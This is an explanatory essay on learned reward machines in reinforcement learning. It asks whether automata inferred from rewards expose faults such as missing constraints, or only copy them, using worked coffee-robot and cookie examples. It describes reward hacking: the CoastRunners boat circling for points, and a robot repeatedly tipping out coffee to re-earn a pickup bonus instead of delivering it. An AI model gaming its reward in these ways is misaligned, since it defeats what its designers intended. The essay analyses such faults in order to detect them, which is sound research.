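# Whether task automata learned from rewards reveal faults in the reward or only copy them

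## What a learned reward machine is, and the question about it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number, called the reward, after each step, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total reward. Somebody has to write the function that produces the reward, usually in ordinary code, and the agent normally receives only its output. A reward machine is another way to write such a function. It is a finite-state machine, a few states with arrows between them, that takes events in the environment as input and outputs the reward for each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed reward machines in 2018 and described them in detail in *Reward Machines* (2020).

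A person can write a reward machine by hand, or an algorithm can infer one from records of what an agent did and what reward followed. A machine inferred this way is called a learned reward machine. Because the algorithm fits the machine to the reward, mistakes in the reward go into the machine too. The machine may be small enough to read, but it is not obvious whether reading it helps anyone notice the mistakes or whether the machine only restates them in another notation.

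### The coffee task

One example task for a robot is to fetch coffee and carry it to the office without stepping on any plants. Toro Icarte and colleagues use nearly the same task on a grid, with breakable decorations instead of plants.

An event is a named high-level fact that the machine can read. This task needs three: "coffee" (the robot reaches the coffee machine), "office" and "plant". At each step, the labelling function takes a raw observation, such as grid coordinates or a camera image, and returns the set of events that hold, which is often empty. The designer usually supplies this function, although *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that learns it along with the machine. A trace is the sequence of events in one episode (one attempt at the task), together with the rewards or the outcome.

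The machine itself has four parts:

- a finite set of states *U*;
- a start state *u*₀;
- a state-transition function δᵤ(*u*, σ), which gives the next state when the machine is in state *u* and reads the set of events σ;
- a reward function δᵣ(*u*, σ), which gives the reward for that step.

Many definitions also include an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for unrecoverable failure. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses both.

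The intended coffee machine has four states and four arrows that matter:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (start) | coffee | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee (start) | plant | Failed (rejecting) | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | office | Delivered (accepting) | 1 |
| Carrying coffee | plant | Failed (rejecting) | 0 |

Anything else leaves the state as it was and pays 0, and no arrow leads out of Delivered or Failed.

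Parac and colleagues work through a short route that suits this machine. The robot starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and goes down two cells to the office. The labelling function returns nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. The machine starts in No coffee, moves to Carrying coffee, stays there for two steps and ends in Delivered. The rewards for the four moves are 0, 0, 0 and 1. A robot that walked straight to the same office cell without coffee would receive 0, so the reward depends on the robot's history as well as its position. The machine's states record the part of that history that affects the reward. If the robot had crossed a plant on the way, the machine would have been in Failed and reaching the office would have given no reward.

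### How the learning works

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) set out the basic loop in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward machine, and the agent trains with that guess, keeping separate estimates of each action's value for each machine state. After every episode, the algorithm runs the events through the current machine and compares the machine's rewards with those the agent received. If they differ, the algorithm stores the episode's events and rewards as a counterexample and looks for the machine with the fewest states that reproduces the rewards in every stored counterexample. The agent then resumes training with the new machine.

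The coffee task illustrates the intermediate guesses this produces. Suppose the environment gives exactly the intended reward, each episode runs for a fixed number of steps even after a failure, and the first guess is a single state that always gives a reward of 0.

1. The robot happens to deliver a coffee. The trace coffee, office pays 0, 1 and contradicts the guess. The smallest machine that fits still has one state, and it pays 1 for every visit to the office.
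2. The robot walks straight to the office and earns 0. Now the fit needs two states, with coffee leading from one to the other and the office paying only in the second.
3. The robot fetches coffee, treads on a plant and reaches the office for nothing. Two states are still enough, provided that the plant arrow leads back to the start. In this machine, trampling a plant costs the robot its coffee and nothing else.
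4. The robot fetches coffee, treads on a plant, fetches coffee again and still earns nothing at the office. Only this trace forces a third state, and it takes further traces to establish that nothing leads out of it.

Each of these machines is the correct output for the data it was learned from. The one in step 1 looks like a reward that omits the coffee, and the one in step 3 looks like a reward that does not penalize trampling plants, though the actual reward has neither fault.

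Delivered and Failed both give a reward of 0 at every later step, so a learner that receives only rewards and minimizes the number of states will merge them. The resulting machine has three states and doesn't distinguish success from failure. Parac and colleagues avoid this by labeling each trace as goal, dead-end (a failure that ends the episode) or incomplete. In the noise-free version of such a method, relearning starts when a goal trace fails to reach the accepting state, a dead-end trace fails to reach the rejecting state, or an incomplete trace reaches either.

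Learners also differ in what they fit the machine to. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, describe one tradition as seeking the smallest machine that "correctly mimics the external reward signal". They prefer a machine that helps predict the agent's next observation. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers a machine without using rewards, from the behaviour of an agent that already acts optimally.

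Xu and colleagues prove that, with long enough episodes, the machine learned in their loop almost surely ends up giving the same rewards as the actual reward function on every sequence of events that can occur. The learned machine may still look different from the one that defined the task, as it did in their driving example, where the two agreed on all attainable sequences. The proof requires episodes of at least 2^(|*M*|+1) × (|*A*|+1) − 1 steps, where |*M*| is the number of environment states and |*A*| the number of machine states. For an office of 108 cells and a four-state machine, that is about 3 × 10³³ steps. Their office experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps and a faster inference method without the guarantee, but the agents still reached optimal policies. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and a machine from an ordinary training run may be far from matching the reward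 function.

### What can be wrong with a reward

Reward misspecification is a difference between the behaviour that earns reward and the behaviour the designer wanted. A missing constraint is a misspecification in which the reward does not enforce a prohibition the designer intended. The coffee reward would have a missing constraint if deliveries earned reward regardless of what happened to the plants. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward by exploiting a misspecification, so a reward can be misspecified without any agent hacking it.

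The standard example of hacking comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a collection of 26 such anecdotes. The researchers training the agent used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

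*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with a formal definition, under which a reward is hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward. "True reward" here means what the designer wanted, but in papers on learning reward machines it usually means the reward the environment actually gives, including any faults. A learner that recovers the "true" machine in this second sense has recovered those faults too.

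### Two answers

On one view, a learned machine lets people inspect a hidden reward. Rewards often reach the agent as black boxes, and sometimes nobody else can read them either. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, learned machines for black-box, history-dependent rewards in the office grid without starting from a list of events. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes finite-state machines among the human-readable forms a reward can take. On this view, a faithful copy helps because it preserves the fault and puts it on one of a few arrows. A designer who could not have listed every prohibition in advance may still see at a glance that the plant arrow is missing. A program can also follow every path through the four states and report whether any of them reaches a reward after a plant.

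This view depends on the machine staying small. Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, call reward machines interpretable but point out that ordinary ones grow large on complex tasks. Their example is a robot that must visit all the yellow checkpoints in any order. The machine has to remember which ones are done, so ten checkpoints require about a thousand states. They address this by labeling the arrows between states with a richer logic, in which "all yellow checkpoints" is a single condition.

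The opposing view is that a machine fitted to the reward can contain no information about what the designer wanted beyond what the reward already held. Suppose two designers write identical reward code, but one cares about plants and forgot to say so, while the other doesn't care. Their agents collect the same traces and the learner returns the same machine to both, so the machine can't be used to work out which designer cared. If *W* is the designer's wishes, *R* the reward and *M* the learned machine, the data depend on *W* only through *R*, so the mutual information *I*(*M*; *W* | *R*) is zero. More data or a better learner only brings *M* closer to *R*.

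The argument seems to me sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out one input.

The list of events usually comes from a person too, and including a plant detector suggests that the designer cared about plants. If "plant" then appears on no arrow in the machine, that is a hint that something is missing. This hint is available only when the designer has included a plant detector.

The two views are compatible on the main point, because the copying argument is about the machine alone, while the inspection argument also includes a reader who knows from elsewhere what the task was for. There is a parallel in work on language models, though it does not involve automata. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstructed the reward implicit in a trained model's behaviour, split it into readable features, and identified those responsible for reward hacking with a reported precision above 90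 percent. The reconstruction made the fault easy to locate, but they still needed a small set of responses already known to be hacked to identify it as a fault.

### A test for exposure

A learned reward machine exposes a fault only if three conditions hold.

1. The fault is present in the machine. The labelling function must have an event for it, and the agent must have produced traces that touch it. A finite machine must also be able to express it, which rules out, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, rewards that depend on an unlimited count of visits to a place.
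2. A reviewer can tell the fault apart from learning errors. The two-state machine that forgives trampled plants fails here, since its diagram would look the same if the reward really did forgive them. Detector mistakes add to the difficulty: Parac and colleagues warn that errors in detecting events lead to incorrect machines.
3. Someone with an independent idea of the task recognises the fault. A program can stand in for that person if it checks the machine against a rule that somebody wrote separately, such as "no reward after a plant".

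Recognising a fault in the reward can require knowing the environment as well as the task. A machine for the CoastRunners score would show that the boat earns points each time it hits a target. That looks harmless until one knows that the targets reappear in a lagoon. Dharna and colleagues also conclude from this case that analysing the reward function alone is not enough.

No published study seems to have tested all three conditions together by planting faults in a reward, learning the machine from it and asking reviewers to find the faults. Studies of how accurately people read formal specifications are relevant to the third condition, but only by analogy.

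## A coffee robot with two faults in its reward

Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, infer an automaton from an agent's experience and list readability among its benefits: "a human can verify that the agent's learnt tasks have no misspecifications". Their automaton records only whether a trace completes the task. A reward machine also records the reward for each step, which gives a reader more to check. The coffee robot lets us test the paper's claim by calculation.

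The example is constructed. Nobody has trained this robot, and its numbers are round ones that keep the arithmetic short. The designer wants coffee in the office and the plants intact, as in the four-state machine above. Early in training the robot almost never completes a delivery, so the designer adds a small bonus for picking up coffee. The designer also forgets about the plants. The reward code now works like this:

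- Picking up coffee with an empty cup pays 0.1.
- Delivering coffee to the office pays 1 and ends the episode.
- Everything else pays 0, including tipping the coffee away and treading on a plant. After a plant the robot simply carries on.

The labelling function has four events: coffee, office, plant and tip (the robot empties its cup). With enough traces, a learner arrives at this machine:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
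|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (start) | coffee | Carrying coffee | 0.1 |
| Carrying coffee | tip | No coffee | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | office | Delivered (accepting) | 1 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 0. Delivered is a separate state only because the traces record that the episode ended successfully there.

### Why the learner copies both faults

In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) express the learner's condition as the equation *H*(λ) = ρ, where *H* is the machine, λ is the sequence of events in a stored trace and ρ is its sequence of rewards. Like Xu and colleagues, they write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with *k* states meets this condition. They try *k* = 1, then 2, and so on, and build the machine from the first solution.

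That formula depends only on the labelling function and the reward code, so the two designers in the previous section get the same machine.

The condition also excludes the machine the designer wanted. On the trace (coffee, office), the robot received 0.1 and then 1, but the intended machine outputs 0 and then 1, so the learner discards it. A trace in which the robot fetched coffee, crossed a plant and reached the office also excludes the intended machine. The robot received 0.1, 0 and 1, whereas the intended machine would have moved to the Failed state at the plant and output 0 at the office. If the learner started with the intended machine as its first guess, it would treat both traces as counterexamples, and relearning would add both faults to the machine.

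This guarantee covers only the traces in the sample. For other sequences of events, the machine's output depends on how the learner generalises, so the copy can be better or worse than the data alone would suggest.

### What the pickup loop is worth

The table contains a loop, because coffee leads from No coffee to Carrying coffee and tip leads back. Each time round the loop gives a reward of 0.1. Whether the robot gains by repeating the loop depends on how long it takes and how much the robot discounts later rewards.

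Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so that a reward counts for 1 percent less with each step of delay. The robot needs 10 steps from one pickup to the next, including the tipping, and also 10 steps from the coffee machine to the office. Counting from the first pickup, a robot that goes straight to the office collects

0.1 + 0.99¹⁰ × 1 ≈ 1.004.

A robot that tips the coffee away and comes back for more, without end, collects

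0.1 × (1 + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 1.046.

The best policy for this reward therefore never delivers any coffee, though its margin is only about 4 percent and an agent might take a long time to find it.

A time limit changes the best plan slightly. Each extra lap before the delivery adds value, so the robot should keep tipping until it has just enough time left to reach the office, and then deliver. In an episode of 1,000 steps with the first pickup at step 10, it would make 99 pickups and one delivery. A designer who monitored only the share of episodes ending in a delivery would see 100%.

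The result is sensitive to the numbers. With legs of 10 steps, the loop beats the delivery when the bonus exceeds 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. A bonus of 0.09 would have been safe: endless pickups would be worth 0.941 and a delivery 0.994. Distance matters as much. The next table keeps the bonus at 0.1 and varies the length of both legs:

| Steps per leg | Endless pickups | Straight delivery |
|---|---|---|
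| 5 | 2.040 | 1.051 |
| 10 | 1.046 | 1.004 |
| 11 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.549 | 0.918 |

Delivery becomes the better choice if each leg takes one more step or if the discount factor is lower. With 10 steps per leg and a discount factor of 0.9, which Toro Icarte and colleagues used in their grid experiments, endless pickups are worth 0.154 and a delivery is worth 0.449.

The learned machine is identical in all these cases except for the size of the bonus. Its diagram shows a rewarded loop, which a careful reader would probably object to on sight. Whether any agent will use the loop depends on the distances and the discount factor, which are not in the diagram.

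### The cycle test

In a machine this small anyone can spot the loop. In a machine with a thousand states, such as the checkpoint example from Ardon and colleagues, a program has to look for it. One way to do so is as follows:

1. List every cycle of arrows that a run from the start state can reach.
2. Give each arrow a typical number of steps.
3. Add up the discounted rewards over one lap and divide by 1 − γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and *n* the number of steps in the lap. The result is the value of repeating the cycle for ever.
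4. Compute the best value available from the same point by going on to an accepting state. Report the cycle if it is worth more.

On the coffee machine only one cycle pays anything. The program compares 1.046 with 1.004 and reports it.

Most of the machinery for this already exists for another purpose. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat a reward machine as a small decision problem in which every arrow is an action that takes one step. They then compute the value *v* of each state *u* by repeating the update

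*v*(*u*) ← max over σ of [ δᵣ(*u*, σ) + γ *v*(δᵤ(*u*, σ)) ]

until the values stop changing. They use the values to give agents helpful intermediate rewards, and they don't propose the method as a check for faults. It would nevertheless pick out the tipping loop. With one step per arrow and a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth 5.03 from the first pickup and a delivery 1.09.

Those figures exaggerate the loop's advantage because they leave out the steps spent walking. With realistic legs of 11 steps, the same machine is safe. The traces record the step counts, since the labelling function returns a set of events at every step, even if it is empty. The learner drops these counts when it compresses the traces into states, so the cycle test needs the traces or the environment as well as the machine.

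The test can raise false alarms, for several reasons.

Some tasks are supposed to loop. Toro Icarte and colleagues reward a simulated cheetah-like robot with 1,000 for each lap between two points, and their machine has no terminal state. One of their office tasks is a patrol of four locations. *RM-VLM* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to write reward machines that return to the initial state and give a reward of +1 for each completed cycle. In step 4 the program assumes that the agent should finish any task with an accepting state. This is a modest assumption about what designers want, and it does not come from the reward.

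A cycle may also be impossible in the environment. If coffee could not be tipped away, no trace would show where the tip arrow should lead, and the learner could point it at any state.

The end of the episode can also cause false alarms. Nothing follows a delivery in the traces, so a learner that receives only events and rewards has no evidence about where the office arrow should lead. If it chooses the No coffee state, the machine appears to give a reward of 1.1 per lap for endless deliveries. The designer can prevent this by recording which traces ended and why.

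Adding up the rewards along whole paths is also safer than judging arrows one at a time. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example that uses potential-based reward shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward, where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the shaped coffee task, with γ = 0.9, breaking a decoration gives a reward of 0.9 or 1.0. These rewards do no harm, because a delivery gives 2, but a learner would copy them and a reader would take them for a serious mistake. Waiting before getting the coffee also gives 0.09 per step, but waiting forever adds up to 0.9, while fetching and delivering the coffee immediately adds up to 1.8.

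The same method would have repaired the pickup bonus. The state Carrying coffee would have a potential of 0.1/0.99, about 0.101, and every other state a potential of 0. The robot would still receive 0.1 for a pickup, but it would lose about 0.001 on each further step with the coffee and 0.101 for tipping. The discounted sum over a lap would then be exactly zero, however long the lap takes.

### The missing plant penalty

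The intended machine has two plant arrows, both leading to Failed, but the learned machine lacks the arrows and the state. A reader therefore sees no suspicious number, and the cycle test does not detect the fault because trampling plants involves no loop. The two faults resemble two kinds of anecdote that Dharna and colleagues collected, in which some agents gamed the training signal and others broke constraints that the developers had taken for granted.

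The plant arrow can be absent for three reasons:

- The reward pays the same whether or not the robot treads on a plant.
- No trace contains a plant, so the learner had nothing to fit.
- The labelling function has no plant event, so a trampled plant looks like empty floor.

We can tell whether a reward is wrong to leave something out only if we know what the designer wanted. In Abate and colleagues' example, an agent collects coffee for a guest on a couch, turns on the television and goes upstairs. The room also has a carpet, which makes no difference to the task, so their automaton correctly leaves it out. But the automaton would look the same if the designer had wanted the agent to keep coffee off the carpet and had forgotten to include that in the reward. A human can therefore use the automaton to verify that the task is correctly specified only if they already know what the task should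 include.

Checking for a missing event is easier, since the designer can read the list of events. Xu and colleagues list three events for their driving task: the car stops at an intersection, the car ends up on a priority road, and the car reaches its destination. They chose these because they were interested only in right-of-way rules. A machine learned from those events could not reveal that the reward ignores pedestrians or speed.

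The designer can rule out missing traces by searching the complete log for a plant followed by a delivery. One such trace is enough for the case where the robot already has its coffee. If the robot received rewards of 0.1, 0 and 1 for coffee, plant and office, in that order, the plant arrow from Carrying coffee must lead back to Carrying coffee, because the office gives a reward in no other state. The sample used for learning may not contain this trace, because Xu and colleagues add a trace only if it contradicts the current machine, and a machine that already ignores plants predicts these rewards correctly.

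Diagrams make the three cases harder to tell apart. Xu and colleagues leave out arrows that return to the same state and give a reward of 0, and *RM-VLM* prompts the language model to do the same "for brevity". The diagram therefore looks the same whether the traces showed that plants have no effect or a default setting filled a gap in the traces.

Some learners fill the gap in a way that is more misleading than leaving it blank. The faster inference method that Xu and colleagues used in their experiments sends every transition missing from the data to a sink, a state with no way out, and gives it a fixed but arbitrary output. If that output is 0 and no trace contains a plant, the machine will have a plant arrow leading to a state where the robot can never earn anything. This looks exactly like the prohibition the designer wanted, but the reward doesn't contain it. A reader who checked the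 diagram against a list of requirements would wrongly conclude that the reward covers plants.

Labelling each trace with its outcome would probably not reveal that the designer forgot the plants. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses goal, dead-end and incomplete traces. Its office tasks all require the agent to avoid decorations, and a decoration appears in its machine as an arrow to the rejecting state. But the outcome labels come from a termination function, which somebody also has to write, and the designer would presumably forget the plants there too. The trace coffee, plant, office would then be labelled "goal", and the learner would have to accept it.

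Detector errors can look like the fault. Verginis and colleagues describe a robot that avoids every obstacle and earns its reward, but its sensors wrongly report an obstacle at the coffee machine. In the recorded trace, the robot appears to have hit an obstacle and still received the full reward. Wrong labels can also give a learned machine extra states that have no counterpart in the reward.

A program can apply the rule "no reward after a plant" by searching for a path where a reward comes after a plant. In the machine learned for the coffee task, it finds the path coffee, plant, office. The designer should then run that sequence in the environment, because the path may come from a default arrow that no trace supports. If the sequence earns a reward, the penalty is indeed missing from the reward function. Someone has to think of plants to write this rule, just as they would to draw an intended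 machine for automatic comparison.

### How many episodes it takes to see the loop

The tipping loop can also be missing from the machine because there is too little data. Suppose that episodes are independent and 1 percent of them include tipping. The probability that *N* episodes contain no tipping is then 0.99ᴺ, which is about 13 percent for 200 episodes. It falls below 5 percent at 299 episodes and below 1 percent at 459. If only one episode in a thousand includes tipping, the probability is 82 percent for 200 episodes and falls below 5 percent at 2,995.

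Real training is less favourable than this formula implies. Once a robot has learned to deliver, it heads straight for the office and tips its coffee only through random exploration, so later episodes add less coverage than earlier ones. Xu and colleagues prove that the agent eventually tries every possible trajectory if it keeps exploring at random for an unlimited number of episodes.

Until a trace includes tipping, the machine shows a bonus of 0.1 on the coffee arrow and a reward of 1 for delivery, which looks like a sensible way to encourage the robot.

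However, a machine can reveal the loop before any robot has earned a second bonus. Suppose the sample contains three traces: office alone, with reward 0; coffee, office, with rewards 0.1 and 1; and coffee, tip, office, with rewards 0.1, 0 and 0. The smallest machine that fits them has two states besides Delivered. The tip arrow must lead to a state in which reaching the office earns no reward, and of the two only No coffee qualifies. A pickup in No coffee earns 0.1, so the machine predicts that a robot can tip out its coffee, fetch more and collect the bonus again, although no trace contains a second pickup. This is much harder to see in a list of the same three traces.

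The prediction might be wrong, because these three traces and the learned loop would be the same if the code gave the bonus only once per episode. The designer can check by running the sequence coffee, tip, coffee once. A second reward of 0.1 confirms the loop, and a reward of 0 is a counterexample that requires an additional state.

If nobody runs that test, an agent that discovers the loop will eventually supply the evidence. In a machine where the tip arrow changes nothing, a second pickup should give a reward of 0. The agent receives 0.1 instead, so the trace becomes a counterexample and the next machine contains the loop. The agent has already begun hacking the reward by then. In their office experiments, Xu and colleagues relearned the machine every 30 episodes, each of up to 1,000 steps, so the correction could come up to 30,000 steps after the first unexpected reward.

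The corrected machine also helps the agent, because machines are learned to speed up training. In those experiments, agents with learned machines reached optimal policies within 150,000 steps, while the two comparison methods had reached only 60 percent of the optimal reward after 200,000. That advantage isn't limited to rewards without faults, so a robot that keeps separate value estimates for No coffee and Carrying coffee should also learn to exploit the tipping loop faster. This is a reason to run the cycle test each time the learner produces a new machine, before training resumes with it.

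The missing plant penalty would not trigger relearning in this way. Once plants have no effect in the machine, a robot that crosses one on its way to the office receives exactly the reward the machine predicts, so destroying plants never produces a counterexample.

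## The cookie task: three machines for one reward

The learner in the coffee example copies the reward because its only aim is to reproduce it. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and colleagues argue for a different aim when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. A one-state machine can describe the reward in their main example, but they prefer a machine with four states.

Three rooms open onto a hallway. The orange room has a button, and pressing it makes a cookie appear at random in the blue or green room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and 0 for everything else. It can then press the button again. If it presses before eating, the old cookie disappears and a new one appears, again at random. The agent sees only the room it is in. The labelling function outputs which room the agent is in, whether that room contains a cookie, and whether the agent has just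 pressed the button or eaten.

### The three machines

The smallest machine has one state, in which eating the cookie gives a reward of 1 and anything else gives 0. A learner that fits rewards exactly would stop at this machine, since it predicts the reward correctly on every trace. But the machine is no use to the agent as memory, because the best move in the hallway depends on whether the agent has pressed the button and where it has already looked, and a single state records neither.

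A second machine has three states. In the first, the best policy is to press the button. In the second, it is to go to the blue room and eat the cookie if there is one. In the third, it is to go to the green room. Together these policies are optimal for the whole task. Looking in the green room first would work equally well, but a reader could mistake "blue before green" for a rule.

The four-state machine tracks what the agent can work out about the cookie:

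| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cookie (start) | button | Somewhere | 0 |
| Somewhere | cookie seen in green, or blue empty | Green | 0 |
| Somewhere | cookie seen in blue, or green empty | Blue | 0 |
| Green or Blue | cookie eaten | No cookie | 1 |
| Green or Blue | button | Somewhere | 0 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this machine perfect, meaning that its state, the current observation and the agent's action predict the next observation and reward as well as the agent's whole history would. They prove that an agent with a perfect machine can act optimally using only the machine's state and the current observation.

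All three machines define the same reward, so the extra states must describe something other than the reward. Parac and colleagues give the usual reading of a reward machine, in which each state encodes how far the agent has advanced towards the goal. That reading fits the coffee machine but not Green and Blue, which are equally close to a cookie and differ only in where the cookie is.

### An objective without rewards

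One way to find a perfect machine would be to fit a model of the next observation and reward to every candidate. Toro Icarte and colleagues consider this too expensive, especially when the observations are images. Their learner checks only which events can follow which:

1. Run every trace through the candidate machine and note the machine's state at each step.
2. For each machine state *u* and current set of events σ, collect the set *N*(*u*, σ) of everything that came next in any trace.
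3. For every step of every trace that has a next step, add log |*N*(*u*, σ)|, the logarithm of the number of members in that set.
4. Among machines with no more than a chosen number of states, pick the one with the smallest total.

If only one thing ever followed, *N*(*u*, σ) has one member and the step adds log 1 = 0 to the total. The total measures how badly the machine would predict the traces if it gave equal probability to every member of *N*(*u*, σ).

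Two short traces, invented for this calculation, show the effect of memory:

- Trace 1: hallway, blue room (empty), hallway, green room (empty).
- Trace 2: hallway, orange room, button, orange room, hallway, blue room (empty), hallway, green room with cookie, cookie eaten.

With a one-state machine, four things can follow the hallway: the orange room, the empty blue room, the empty green room and the green room with a cookie. Another step follows the hallway five times, so the hallway adds 5 log 4. The orange room occurs twice and has two successors, the button and the hallway, so it adds 2 log 2. Everything else has one successor and adds nothing. The total, with natural logarithms, is about 8.32.

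The four-state machine stays in No cookie throughout trace 1 and until the button press in trace 2. The hallway occurs three times in that state and has three successors, which adds 3 log 3, or about 3.30. The button press moves the machine to Somewhere, where the hallway leads only to the blue room. The empty blue room then moves it to Green, where the hallway leads only to the cookie. The orange room now has a single successor in each state, so the total stays at 3.30.

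The three-state machine also scores 3.30, because neither trace needs the missing state. A third trace could run hallway, orange room, button, orange room, hallway, green room (empty), hallway, blue room with cookie. Adding it would bring the totals to 5.78 for the four-state machine and 7.69 for the three-state machine, if an empty green room doesn't change the three-state machine's state.

Given only the first two traces, however, the learner would prefer a different four-state machine to both of these. It scores 2 log 2, or about 1.39, by keeping a separate state for a robot that looked in the blue room before pressing the button. The extra state improves the score because that robot happened to go to the green room next, so more traces would remove the advantage.

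The objective also has no penalty for extra states below the limit. When Toro Icarte and colleagues ran their best search method on a million recorded steps of the cookie task, raising the limit from five states to ten lowered the average total only from 26,462.6 to 26,461.7. Because even a tiny improvement favors the larger machine, a reviewer may have to read ten states when four would be enough.

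None of these totals depends on the rewards. If eating the cookie in trace 2 had given the robot a reward of -5 instead of 1, every figure above would be the same.

### Rewards filled in as averages

The learner adds rewards after it has chosen the states and transitions. For each state *u* and set of events σ, Toro Icarte and colleagues set

δᵣ(*u*, σ) = (sum of rewards received when the machine read σ in state *u*) / (number of such steps + ε),

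where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They need these averages for only one of their two training methods, which uses the machine to work out what each experience would have paid in other machine states. The other method trains on the rewards that come directly from the environment. An agent can therefore perform well even if the rewards in its machine's diagram are wrong.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* also describes a method that finds the transitions first and leaves the rewards to a separate step, but the method learns from the behaviour of an agent that already acts well.

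Averaging can hide a fault. Suppose a bug in the coffee robot's reward code gives a reward of 1 for 100 of 1,000 recorded pickups and 0 for the other 900, all with the same machine state and events. The machine would then show a reward of about 0.1, the same as it would for the designer's deliberate bonus of 0.1.

If the bug gives the reward at random, 0.1 is the correct expected reward and the cycle test from the coffee example still works. But the reward may depend on something the labelling function does not output, such as the side from which the robot approaches the coffee machine. A robot that can see which side it is on could then collect a reward of 1 every time. With 10 steps between pickups and a discount factor of 0.99, endless pickups would be worth 10.46, but the cycle test would give 1.046.

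Storing the lowest and highest reward next to each average would expose this bug. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) defines a probability distribution over rewards for each state and set of events, instead of a single number, which would also work. A learner that requires an exact fit would find no machine if the same sequence of events gave a reward of 1 on one occasion and 0 on another. That failure would at least show the designer that the events leave out something that affects the reward.

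### What an auditor can misread

The robot receives the reward for eating any cookie. In the four-state diagram, every path to a reward begins with the button, but only because the rooms contain no cookies until the robot presses it. A reader of the diagram might wrongly conclude that the reward itself requires pressing the button first.

The averages make this misreading worse. No trace contains a robot eating a cookie in the state No cookie, so the formula gives 0 divided by ε, which is 0. The learned machine then appears to give no reward for a cookie that the robot did not order. A designer can check this by putting a cookie in the blue room before the episode starts and letting the robot eat it, which actually gives a reward of 1.

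To separate the reward from the environment, a program could merge all states that give the same rewards for every sequence of events that can occur. This would reduce the cookie machine to one state, but the coffee machine would still need separate states for No coffee and Carrying coffee. A standard minimisation program would keep No cookie separate because eating there gives 0, even though eating is impossible in that state. The program therefore needs information about which sequences are impossible, which has to come from the environment or from someone who understands it.

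Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, used the same four-state machine as the true reward function in a modified cookie task. Their learner recovered it from the rewards in all ten trials, taking about a second each time. In their version, eating leaves crumbs, and the labelling function reports the crumbs instead of the act of eating. The crumbs presumably remain in view after the rewarded step, so the reward now depends on memory, which it did not in the original task. A reader cannot tell from the diagram that the machine describes the reward in their experiment but mostly describes the rooms in the original.

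The learner can also make the opposite error and leave out part of the history that affects the reward, because that part does not help to predict observations. In the original coffee task, the floor between the coffee machine, the plants and the office is open, so a robot with coffee can walk to all the same places as a robot without it. A Carrying coffee state therefore does not narrow down what comes next, and the learner can merge it with No coffee. If 30 percent of the recorded office visits earned the reward, the merged machine shows 0.3 for every visit, and its diagram omits the requirement to bring coffee even though the reward depends on it. The diagram could omit a plant penalty in the same way.

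*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* studies tasks of this kind, in which the next observation depends only on the current observation and the action. The machine's state therefore affects the reward but not the next observation.

Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. In one of their examples, a hidden force drags the agent downwards until it presses a button, and the best plan is to press the button and then eat the cookie. A perfect machine would record whether the force is on. Their method may not learn such a machine, because the force changes how likely a move is to succeed without changing which events can follow.

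### When the machine gets corrected

Relearning works the same way. In the system that Toro Icarte and colleagues built, the learner looks for a new machine when the agent observes something outside *N*(*u*, σ), not when it receives an unexpected reward. If the reward code suddenly gave 50 for a cookie, that reward would not trigger relearning, though the averages would change the next time relearning happened.

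*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), a follow-up to the work of Rens and Raskin, describes a learner that does treat a wrongly predicted reward as a counterexample. An expert also estimates how much reward a good agent should earn. If the best policy for the learned machine is worth less than this estimate, the learner treats the machine as wrong and acts at random until it finds a counterexample. If the policy is worth more, the agent simply follows it.

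This expert estimate is one of the few points where these systems use someone's independent idea of the task. It is meant to catch a machine that has missed a source of reward. An agent that has found an exploit will often earn more than the expert expected, so an auditor would also want a warning when the value is suspiciously high.

### Why a model of the environment can still help

A one-state machine for the cookie task shows that each cookie gives a reward of 1, but not that the robot can produce cookies without limit. The four-state machine has a loop from No cookie through the button and back, with a reward of 1 on each lap. If the designer had wanted the robot to fetch one cookie and stop, this loop would reveal the fault in the reward.

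A machine fitted only to the CoastRunners score could likewise leave out the fact that the targets reappear. Recording whether the targets are present would help a machine that predicts observations, provided that the labelling function reports them and the boat cannot always see them.

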